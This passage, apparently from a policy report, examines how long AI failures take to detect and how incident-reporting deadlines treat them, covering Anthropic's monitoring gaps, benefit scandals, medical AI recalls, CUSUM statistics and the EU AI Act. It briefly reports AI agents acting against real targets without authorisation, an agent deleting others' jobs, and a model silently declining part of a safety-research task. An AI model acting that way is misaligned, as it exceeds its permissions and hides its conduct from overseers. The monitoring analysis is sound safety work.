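The delay came from gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had built up its monitoring of internal AI agents but neglected tests, especially those run by outside partners. The company watched some high-risk tests live, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, puts the sampling rate for the kind of traffic involved in the incidents at 0.2%.

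Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that the April incident had gone undetected for "roughly three months". He added that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The chronology supports him, although his letter was meant to put pressure on the company. The search began only after a disclosure by OpenAI, a competitor. If OpenAI had published a month later, the delay would probably have been a month longer.

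He also complained that Anthropic had not answered whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. If somebody had, the company missed a signal, and the published delay does not measure the time until someone first noticed. A team at OpenAI had seen agents with forbidden internet access about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

AI failures can be noticed quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using several companies' models and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. The institute reported this on 4 August, a week after the last runs. The timing helped, because OpenAI had just publicly described what to look for.

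### Safeguards that were off

A missing safeguard can be harder to notice than a break-in because everything else keeps working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, based on the risk report Anthropic published on 14 August 2026.

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and give feedback on them. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Other companies had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those companies.

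A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of anything they would have flagged. The log was empty, just as it would have been if every contractor had asked harmless questions, so staff who checked it would have found no problems.

These dates and numbers come from Anthropic. The website rud.is repeats the period and both totals from the risk report, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a gap of almost a year at the same scale.

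After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search the old conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and contractors hired to test the safeguards by attacking them had produced 378. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen conversations from the contractors. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations dealt with knowledge that could be used for good or harm.

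Anthropic therefore considers it very unlikely that the gap caused real danger. The search was thorough for the material it covered, but according to rud.is, that material was the transcripts the company had retained, so deleted conversations couldn't be checked. The Next Web reports that the discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that other gaps of this kind existed without its knowledge.

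The gap had already distorted Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, which rated the danger as very low without considering the contractors' platforms. The company has since revised that rating to low. Anyone who trusted the February report was relying on a safeguard that had been partly off for nine months.

Anthropic disclosed several smaller failures in the same document, and people discovered them in quite different ways:

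- Contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it.
- A model helping with safety research quietly declined to invent new ways of making models misbehave, while continuing with the rest of the task. A researcher discovered this three days later by reading through the notebook of results.
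- An AI agent deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs on a sensitive system. Nobody was monitoring the agent, and the company found out because the jobs were gone.
- Filters that should have kept certain research transcripts out of the training data were wrongly configured, so they did nothing for several generations of models. Staff noticed only when they investigated a recent model's odd behaviour.

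The deleted jobs were detected early because of the damage they caused. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. The problem with the training filters, by contrast, had no visible effect on any one day. Anthropic now suspects that every model it has released with knowledge of events after December 2024 learned from some of the transcripts.

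Developers can also keep finding the same kind of fault when they search again. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish its models for their written reasoning during training, because that could teach them to hide what they are thinking. Several times, it believed it had removed almost all the errors that caused such rewards or punishments, then found more. When a company reports the date it "found" such a problem, that may be only the date it first found part of it.

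All this evidence comes from Anthropic, which is unusually open, and it does not show that Anthropic's safeguards fail more often than its rivals' do. thezvi observes that the company disclosed much of this information voluntarily, and The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The missing filters led to no known harm, so they would not have been a serious incident under the AI Act, and a deadline for reporting serious incidents would not have required a report on them.

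### Benefit decisions in the Netherlands and Australia

Two scandals over government benefits lasted for years, but the authorities had warnings for much of that time. The time before someone knew about a failure therefore has to be separated from the time before anyone acted on it.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a self-learning model that scored benefit claims by how likely they were to be wrong. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials checked the high-scoring claims and could demand a whole year's childcare benefit back over small errors. The model was only part of the childcare benefits scandal. For example, a fraud team singled out hundreds of families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the authority stopped their benefits in 2014.

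Those families knew at once that they had lost their money, but no single family could easily tell that its loss was part of a pattern. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of them that August. An official committee recommended compensation in November 2019, and the government accepted. The cabinet resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

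An official finding on the model's use of nationality took even longer. In July 2020, about seven years after the model was introduced, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority had processed nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The people who built the model presumably knew that it used nationality, but they either did not recognize this as discriminatory or ignored that it was.

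Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, the calculation assigned A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including those without work. This could produce a debt that did not exist.

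| | Netherlands (Eindhoven families) | Australia (Robodebt) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 2014 | July 2015, in a pilot |
| Internal legal warning | March 2017 | December 2014 |
| Ombudsman's report | August 2017 | April 2017 |
| Government gave way | November 2019 | November 2019 |
| Time from warning to action | 2 years 8 months | 4 years 11 months |

Australian government lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging income in this way did not appear to fit the law. The scheme began anyway and expanded sharply in 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report criticised how the scheme treated people but did not decide whether it was lawful. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019 and announced in May 2020 that it would refund A$721 million. Better monitoring could have counted the wrong debts sooner, but the government's lawyers had already raised the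 legal problem.

If a law had required both authorities to report such failures to an independent regulator, the deadline would have depended heavily on whose knowledge started the reporting period. If any employee's knowledge counted, the period would have started in March 2017 in the Netherlands and on the first day of the scheme in Australia. If only senior officials' knowledge counted, it could have started years later, because they could say that the advice had never reached them.

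The evidence for these dates is strong because official inquiries could demand internal memos that a company would normally keep private. But governments set up such inquiries only for scandals of this size, so there may be no public timeline for similar failures that affected a few hundred people.

### Medical AI and recalls

There is much less evidence on failures like the X-ray company's, in which a system keeps running but gives poor answers. One of the best-known cases is a model from the American software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong and colleagues (2021), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, tested it on the records of 27,697 patients treated at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

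The model may never have worked well at that hospital, so its performance probably didn't decline gradually. The public learned of the result in June 2021, 20 months after the last patient in the study, and only because researchers had compared the model's warnings with what later happened to patients. The study doesn't show when other hospitals first had reason to doubt the model, or whether some had quietly stopped trusting it.

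Recalls provide a larger sample. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

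That interval runs from FDA authorisation to recall, so it doesn't measure how long a fault took to detect. A software update may introduce a fault years after authorisation, and the recall may come long after the manufacturer finds it. The sample also favours early recalls, because many AI devices are new. A device authorised in the summer of 2024 had not been on the market long enough to have a late recall.

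The other 890 devices had no recall. Some of them are surely sound, and others may have faults that nobody has found, but the recall records look the same for both. In *npj Digital Medicine*, Babic and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in adverse event reports. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all of the 943 reports they studied, which involved AI devices and dated from 2010 to 2023. Some failures, such as an obviously wrong blood sugar reading, are probably much easier for users to notice than a missed shadow on a scan. That would explain the pattern better than nearly all the problems occurring in so few products.

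### Comparison with ordinary cyberattacks

Security companies have measured detection times for years, and their figures are the usual benchmark. Google's Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients. Its annual *M-Trends* reports put the median time between a break-in and its detection at 11 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a mean of 181 days to identify a breach.

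Much of this difference could come from the choice of average. If five companies find their intruders after 3, 8, 11, 40 and 600 days, the median is 11 days and the mean is 132. The two firms also study different events. Mandiant counts intrusions that led someone to hire its investigators, while IBM's researchers interview organisations that have had data breaches, including accidental ones. Neither firm can count intrusions that nobody has discovered. Both sell security services and benefit when customers worry about slow detection.

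Anthropic's April break-in went unnoticed for six to eight times as long as Mandiant's 2025 median, but only about half to two thirds as long as IBM's mean. A company in its position could therefore look quick or slow depending on the benchmark, and the company and its critics could each choose the one that suited them. The median is probably the fairer comparison for a single case, because a few extremely long intrusions can raise a mean a lot.

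Attackers sometimes alert their victims to an ordinary cyberattack, but most AI failures, such as a model overlooking collapsed lungs, involve no attacker who would do so. In Mandiant's figures for 2024, victims who found the intrusion themselves took a median of 10 days, and those who heard from an outside party such as the police took 26. When the attacker made contact, usually to demand a ransom, the median was 5 days. These cases lower the overall median without any improvement in the victims' monitoring.

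## Why a gradual or rare failure takes time to detect

An insurer uses an AI system to decide claims, and the system normally gets 5% of them wrong. A software update raises that to 7%. The extra mistakes look just like the old ones, so nobody can recognise the fault from a single wrong decision. It shows only in the error rate, which takes many cases to measure.

Suppose staff check 25 decisions a day, or 175 a week. They can expect to find about 9 errors in a normal week and 12 in a week after the update. But about one normal week in six has 12 errors or more by chance, so a manager who raised the alarm at 12 would raise a false alarm eight or nine times a year. If the manager instead waited for a week with 20 errors, the faulty system would run for about ten months on average before the alarm.

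Plotting the data doesn't necessarily reveal a small change. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) plots a series of measurements whose average rises partway through by a tenth of a standard deviation. The rise isn't visible in the plot, and a detection algorithm needed about 500 measurements after the rise to detect it.

### The CUSUM procedure

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Data arrive one at a time, and the monitor should raise an alarm soon after a change but seldom before one. A standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control. It keeps a running total of the evidence, whereas earlier control charts judged each measurement on its own and so were slow to show small changes.

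For the insurer, it works like this:

1. Choose the normal error rate, 5%, and a faulty rate worth catching, 7%.
2. Start the total at zero and update it after each checked case. A wrong decision is likelier under the faulty rate, so it adds ln(0.07/0.05), or 0.336. A correct decision is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.93/0.95), or −0.021.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
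4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

One error raises the total by as much as nearly 16 correct decisions lower it. At the normal rate there are 19 correct decisions for every error, so the total keeps falling back to zero, but at the faulty rate there are only about 13, so it climbs. Without the reset in step 3, a year of normal results would build up a large negative total, and errors from a new fault would have to cancel it before they could trigger an alarm.

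In symbols, S(n) is the total after n cases, x(n) is the result of the nth check, and f0 and f1 give the probability of that result under the normal and faulty rates:

S(0) = 0

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + ln[f1(x(n)) / f0(x(n))])

The alarm sounds when S(n) reaches the threshold b.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the minimum possible as false alarms become rarer, and later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that these results assume the cases are independent and the monitor knows both error patterns in advance.

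### How long detection takes

The delay depends on two quantities. A is the average number of checked cases between false alarms when nothing is wrong, so a higher A means fewer false alarms. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the faulty pattern of errors differs from the normal one. In CUSUM, it is the average amount that each case contributes to the total once the fault has begun. If p is the normal error rate and q the faulty one:

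D = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln[(1−q)/(1−p)]

A threshold of ln(A) is high enough to keep false alarms down to one in A cases or fewer. Since the total climbs by about D per case, the smallest achievable average delay, in checked cases, is approximately:

ln(A) / D

For the insurer, D is about 0.00377. If it accepts one false alarm per 100,000 checked cases, ln(A) is about 11.5 and detection takes about 3,060 cases. That is 122 days at 25 checks a day, or 12 days at 250. The table shows the same calculation for other faults.

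| Error rate rises from 5% to | D | Checked cases needed | Days at 25 a day | Days at 250 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.00099 | 11,600 | 464 | 46 |
| 7% | 0.00377 | 3,060 | 122 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 557 | 22 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 82 | 3 | Less than 1 |

The detection delay depends most on the size of the rise. A rise of one percentage point takes nearly four times as many cases to detect as a rise of two. The tolerated rate of false alarms matters much less, because the formula uses its logarithm. Allowing only one false alarm per million cases instead of one per 100,000 lengthens the delay by about 610 cases, or 20%.

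But A is measured in cases, so checking more claims each day makes false alarms more frequent. One false alarm per 100,000 cases is one every 11 years at 25 checks a day, but one every 13 months at 250. If the insurer checked ten times as many claims and still wanted only one false alarm in 11 years, it would have to raise A to a million, and detection would take about 15 days instead of 12.

The formula is a first approximation, and it overstates the delay for small changes. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show that the average gap between false alarms is a multiple of e^b. For the insurer, that multiple is roughly 300, so a threshold b of about 5.8 would keep false alarms to one in 100,000 cases. The average delay would then be about 1,300 cases, which is 52 days at 25 checks a day and 5 days at 250. The figure of 3,060 cases is therefore a cautious estimate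 for planning, not a strict minimum.

Real monitors can also be much slower than the formula suggests. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the formula to detecting when a language model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (the word fragments that models write in), the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Counting the missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Much of the gap arose because the detector's score used less than a quarter of the evidence in the data.

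Checks on a model may also not be independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change detection for hallucinations, refusals and error rates in particular groups, but warns that successive interactions with a language model influence one another. Twenty-five checks from one long conversation may provide far less evidence than checks on 25 separate customers.

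### Faults that grow slowly or happen rarely

The insurer's error rate jumped on one day. If it had risen gradually from 5% to 7% over 200 days, the CUSUM total would not have tended to climb until the rate reached about 5.9%, after about 95 days. A company can delay detection further by recalculating its normal rate every month from recent data, because each small increase then becomes part of the normal rate.

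In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) find that gradual shifts in the data often cause large losses of accuracy that nobody notices. Their method estimates a model's current accuracy without the true outcomes. When the estimate becomes too uncertain, the method selects cases for people to check.

Rare errors are hard to find because a sample of cases seldom includes one. Suppose the insurer's system wrongly cancels 1 policy in 10,000, and a fault doubles that rate. At 250 checks a day, staff would come across such an error about every 40 days before the fault and every 20 days after it. Even with the fault, nearly half of all 15-day periods would contain none. Complaints may work better than checks, because any affected customer can complain, whereas staff see only the cases in their sample. Some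 rare failures, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, are serious enough that one case should be enough to reveal the problem if somebody recognises it.

A monitor must also look for the right kind of change, which is difficult when the system produces free text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that have a fixed target with adaptive monitors, which revise their guess about what has changed as data arrive. The adaptive monitors were generally faster at the same false-alarm level. One test used clinical notes that an AI scribe had drafted at a San Francisco hospital system, from the 60 days before and after a model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update sooner, but many of the doctors thought the update had improved the notes. Such an alarm shows that something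 has changed, but someone still has to find out whether the change is harmful.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The 122-day estimate holds only if staff can tell immediately whether a decision was wrong. A lender may have to wait months to learn whether a borrower repays. If the insurer could identify errors only after 180 days, detection would take about 302 days at 25 checks a day and 192 days at 250. Ten times as much checking would therefore shorten the delay by only about a third.

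*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how waiting for outcomes affects a detector that sounds an alarm when a model's positive predictions become less reliable. The alarm sounded soon after the decline began when outcomes were available instantly, but it never sounded during the simulation when they were delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health care.

Monitoring the system's inputs instead of its errors can avoid this delay. In the X-ray case, the new scanners produced darker images, so a check on image brightness could have raised an alarm in March, before anyone knew of a missed collapsed lung. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, points out that such methods don't need data on outcomes but may flag harmless changes.

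Monitoring without outcomes also misses faults that leave the inputs unchanged. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) added artificial changes to about 590,000 payment transactions and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Monitoring without outcomes caught every change that affected what the transactions looked like, but missed the one that changed only how likely similar-looking transactions were to be fraudulent. Fraudsters try to create this kind of change when they imitate ordinary customers.

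In medicine, a correct warning can also look wrong afterwards. If a model predicts an infection and a doctor prevents it, the record shows a patient who never fell ill. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* explains that this makes a decline in the model's performance hard to detect, and that the bias in the records grows as the model gets better at helping patients. For comparison, hospitals could withhold warnings about a random group of patients, but those patients might come to harm.

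### Outcomes that nobody sees

A loan that a lender's model wrongly approves may eventually default, but a wrongly rejected applicant has no repayment record to reveal the mistake. A lender that monitors only defaults could therefore see its results improve while its model rejects more and more people who would have repaid.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve this. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which only a quarter of outcomes are visible and two opposite prediction rules have identical records. Either rule could be much riskier than the other, depending on the people whose outcomes are hidden. Lenders have long tried to use accepted applicants to infer how rejected ones would have behaved. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik found that this works only under narrow conditions.

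The better remedy is to recover some of the hidden outcomes. Mansouri tested this by hiding some of the results for loans whose repayment was known. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how informative they would be, removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large errors, compared with 16% for a random selection. A real lender, though, may have to lend to people its model would reject before there is an outcome to reveal. An employer can ask a recruiter to reread a sample of rejected applications, which costs less, but this reveals the recruiter's opinion rather than how the applicants would have done the job.

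### Harm that is spread out

A fault may affect only one group of people. Suppose the insurer's error rate doubles from 5% to 10% for disabled customers, who make up a tenth of its claims. The overall rate rises only to 5.5%. If the insurer could monitor those customers' claims separately, it would gain about eight times as much evidence per day as from monitoring all claims together, despite checking only a tenth as many. But it may not know which customers are disabled, partly because data protection law restricts the use of health data.

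A company can make some comparisons without knowing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a company can measure differences in acceptance rates between groups directly. The company still has to know who belongs to each group, and a difference in acceptance rates doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong.

Complaints are another source of evidence. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose pooling individual reports and testing, as they arrive, whether any group is overrepresented. For example, a group that makes up 20% of customers but 35% of complaints is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. If its members are at most 25% more likely than average to report a given harm, they suffer that harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average customer. On real vaccine and mortgage data, the method found groups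 already known to be at a disadvantage, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem. The method requires knowing each group's share of the population and which group each complainant belongs to.

Harm can also be spread across deployers. Suppose ten hospitals use the same system and each checks 25 cases a day. If a fault raises the error rate from 5% to 7% at all of them, each hospital alone would take about 122 days to find it, but the provider could find it in 12 by pooling their results. If the fault affects only one hospital, as in the X-ray case, the pooled rate rises to just 5.2% and pooling hides the problem. The provider therefore needs a separate total for each hospital as well as a combined one, which will lead to more false alarms. It also needs the hospitals to send in their results.

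In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this at two British hospital trusts, using old chest X-rays and two commercial AI products. Each trust processed its own images and shared only aggregated results. The researchers used CUSUM charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to look for a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report a given finding. The charts signalled few changes. The study shows that such monitoring is practical, but it doesn't measure how quickly the charts detect a fault, because the researchers had not planted one. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

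Two of the study's difficulties would also affect a working system. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data too late, so they could report CUSUM results only for the other trust. At one trust, the staff reviewing the AI's output agreed with it more often over time, which may mean they had started to rely on it. If reviewers become less critical, the measured error rate can fall while the true rate stays the same or rises.

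### What a company can control

A single legal limit on detection time would be much harder to meet for some of these failures than for others. If the limit were 30 days, an insurer making 25 checks a day would normally find a rise in the error rate from 5% to 20% within the first week, but would usually take longer than 30 days to find a rise to 7%, even with a finely tuned threshold. At 250 checks a day, it would usually find both in time. A lender that learns of errors only after six months could not meet the limit through outcome checks, however many it made. A one-year limit would be more practical for the lender, but would require almost nothing of an insurer whose system had begun to get one claim in five wrong.

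Companies can shorten the delay most directly by checking more cases, since they don't choose how large a fault will be and often can't make outcomes arrive sooner. Tolerating more false alarms helps only a little, but doubling the number of cases checked roughly halves the delay where results are available at once. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists reread a random sample of the images an AI has classified as normal, because reports of harm alone are unlikely to be enough.

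Checking claims costs money. If each check takes five minutes, 25 checks a day take about two hours of staff time and 250 take about 21 hours. Doing 250 a day may be reasonable for a large insurer but not for a small clinic. A possible injury also justifies more checking than a small billing error.

The same arithmetic could help a regulator decide when a company should have known about a failure. If a careful insurer would check 250 claims a day, it would find the rise to 7% after about 12 days on average. But delays a third shorter or longer than that are common, so the calculation gives only a range of dates.

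## How deadlines treat a failure discovered months late

On 1 March 2028, a lender in an EU country updates the AI model that scores its loan applicants. The new version gives too much weight to postcodes, which disadvantages an ethnic minority. The lender gets 40 applications a day from this group and should reject about 10 of them, but it now rejects 11. Nobody notices until 1 December, 275 days later, when an analyst compares approval rates between neighbourhoods.

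In this invented case, the lender built the model and first used it in January 2028, so it is both provider and deployer. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a leasing industry body, and the rules for such systems apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a nearly identical example of a serious incident: a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. A lender that reports its computer incidents under DORA would still have to report this one under Article 73, because the draft doesn't exempt infringements of fundamental rights.

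The ordinary limit of 15 days applies. The table compares it with a shorter limit and with faster detection.

| Rule or practice | The regulator hears by | Days since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 15-day limit | 16 December | 290 |
| 3-day limit | 4 December | 278 |
| 15-day limit, and the lender finds the fault in half the time | About 1 August | About 153 |

The 3-day limit brings the report forward by 12 days, while halving the time to detection brings it forward by more than four months. If the lender repairs the model on the day it finds the fault, the shorter limit doesn't save any applicants from wrongful rejection, but the faster detection saves nearly 140.

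### Responsibility for the lost months

A report on 16 December is on time under Article 73, and would be even if the fault had gone unnoticed for five years. The length of the delay could matter slightly, because the reporting period must take account of the incident's severity, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. An authority might therefore argue that a failure affecting 275 people called for a report within a few days, but that would only shorten the time allowed for reporting after discovery.

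To hold the lender responsible for the nine months before, the authority would need to rely on another duty, most obviously Article 72, which requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks. The provider writes its own monitoring plan. If the lender promised in its plan to compare approval rates every quarter and didn't do so in June or September, the authority has a strong case. If the lender promised only a yearly comparison, it kept to its plan, and the authority would have to show that one check a year was too few. The Commission must issue guidance on these plans by 2 September 2027, which may make that easier to show.

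Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor their systems, but a regulated financial institution meets this duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Equality law could make the lender liable for its rejections from 1 March onwards, because indirect discrimination generally doesn't depend on what the lender knew or intended. The delay in discovering the failure may therefore cost the lender a lot in court without making its report late.

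### Failures that ended before anyone found them

Suppose the lender had replaced the model on 1 September for unrelated reasons, and the analyst had found the fault in old data on 1 December. Article 73 requires a report on "any serious incident" and makes no exception for one that is over. The report would still be useful, because 184 people might want the lender to reconsider their applications and other lenders might be making the same mistake. But there would no longer be any harm to stop, so the case for reporting within days would be weaker.

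### Harms that are serious only in total

One rejected loan is usually a modest harm, and the lender can often defend the decision. The Commission's draft would require a provider to report only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. This threshold is meant to spare authorities from reports that need no action, but the draft doesn't specify how many people must be affected for the scale to count as large.

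By 1 April the model has wrongly rejected 31 people. If the lender had found the fault then, it could plausibly have decided that the scale was too small to report. Letting it skip the report would reward good monitoring but conflict with the draft's first aim, which is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. Another lender with the same fault would learn nothing from the case.

The threshold also makes the date of onset ambiguous. The incident could have begun on 1 March, when the wrongful rejections started, or on the day there were enough of them to count as large-scale. The earlier date is better for measuring detection latency because it doesn't depend on the definition of "large-scale".

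Sidhu and colleagues describe an argument for reporting all incidents, since harms that look insignificant individually can be severe when added together. They also acknowledge that this would mean more work for companies and authorities. DORA's rule for recurring incidents, which counts small incidents with the same apparent cause together, is probably a better model for the lender. Someone would have to add up the incidents regularly, but the lender wouldn't have to file 275 separate reports.

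### Failures older than the duty to report

A failure can also begin before the law requires anyone to report it. Suppose the faulty update was in October 2027 and the lender discovered it in July 2028. The model would have been in use before the rules began to apply on 2 December 2027. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 111(2) exempts such systems unless their design changes significantly. The lender would owe no report, although the discrimination had continued for seven months after that date.

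The law is less clear when a system loses the exemption. Say the lender redesigned the model in February 2028 and discovered in July that the old version had discriminated the previous autumn. The Act applied to the lender when it became aware of the failure but not when the failure happened. Since the deadline runs from awareness, the lender arguably must report. The lender could reply that the old version was never subject to the Act. Article 73 doesn't settle the point, but a one-sentence amendment would.

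Similarly, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

### Records that no longer exist

By 1 December, the lender may be unable to reconstruct how the failure began. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the lender keeps them for exactly six months, it has deleted everything from before 1 June, which covers the first 92 of the 275 days. The missing logs include about 1,000 rejections from the affected group, including those of about 92 people who should have got a loan.

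If the deletion is automatic, it also continues after the discovery, and the lender could lose another 15 days of logs by the time it reports on 16 December. Under the Commission's draft, a provider must not change log files before telling the authorities. Scheduled deletion is probably the easiest way to lose evidence by accident, but neither the draft nor Article 73 expressly requires a provider to stop it.

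Six months is the minimum time for keeping logs. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which arguably means more than a year for a lender that compares approval rates once a year. Other laws can shorten or lengthen the period. Data protection law may require earlier deletion, while regulated financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. The six-month minimum is therefore more likely to be a problem for an employer with a hiring system than for a bank.

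| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk AI system, EU | 6 months |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk AI system, EU | 10 years after the system reaches the market or enters service |
| Consumer loan applications and the information used to assess them, US | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant |
| Written reports on security events at nuclear sites, US | 3 years after the report |

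The American lending period comes from Regulation B, the federal rules against credit discrimination. A US lender that followed it would still have the applications from March. The nuclear period is a weaker comparison because, in the version of the rules on the legal website FindLaw, it covers finished reports rather than raw data. Oddly, under the AI Act, an authority could read in 2037 how the lender had designed its model, but might not be able to find out in December 2028 whom the model had rejected that spring.

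The lender could keep monthly totals of applications and approvals by neighbourhood, which take little storage. These would show that the problem began in March even if the individual records were gone, but not which people to contact.

### The American nuclear rule

Nuclear regulations in the United States limit how far back the duty to report goes. *Licensee event report system*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a plant operator to send a written report within 60 days of discovering certain events, if they occurred within the three years before discovery. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the same three-year limit for urgent notices of non-emergency events.

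The Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced the limit in a reform that it explained in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000). Most commenters, who were largely plant operators, wanted a two-year limit, which would cover one refuelling cycle. They argued that searching for older events could take significant effort and did little for safety. The Commission chose three years because it tracked plants' performance over that period. It thought the extra year of searching would be a minimal burden, since operators rarely found such old events.

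The reform also separated past failures from continuing ones. If an operator discovers a condition that could still stop an important safety system from working, the operator must notify the regulator within eight hours. If the condition has already ended, the operator doesn't have to give this notice but may still have to file a written report. The regulator extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60. Commenters expected this to give operators time for engineering evaluations and to reduce the number of corrections.

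A three-year limit would easily cover the lender's failure. But with only six months of logs, the lender could have to report an event it had no means of reconstructing. A limit also gives companies a slight incentive to discover failures slowly, since they would not have to report one found more than three years after it ended. That drawback seems acceptable because the limit spares companies from searching old records indefinitely, but it is less acceptable if the people harmed could still get compensation.

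### What the report forms ask

A regulator can't measure detection latency unless the report gives the dates of onset and detection separately. Few reporting rules require both.

| Form or rule | Start of the failure | Date of detection | How the organisation found it | Reason for a long delay before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI Act form for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | No | No |
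| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Yes, or an estimate | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| US nuclear event report | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes | Not listed |

The draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is strongest on dates. It has fields for when the incident started, ended and was detected, and for the day the company realised it had to report. If the lender's analyst found the fault on 1 December and its lawyers recognised a serious incident on 8 December, the authority would see both dates and could ask about the week between them.

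The form also has a field for the estimated number of "users affected". A literal reading would leave out everyone the lender wrongly rejected, because the model's users are the lender's own staff. Changing the label to "people affected" would include them.

The Commission published a separate form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the form's fields match the information required under the Code.

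Reporting in stages makes it easier to ask companies when a failure began, because the start of an old failure is often one of the last things they establish. The lender could report on 2 December that its model disadvantages a group, then add when the problem began once engineers had examined the March update. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, but the draft form includes a question about when the authority can expect the next report.

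### Requiring dates of onset and detection

Requiring both dates would be the easiest reform. For high-risk AI systems, the Commission would mainly need to finalise its form and define the terms.

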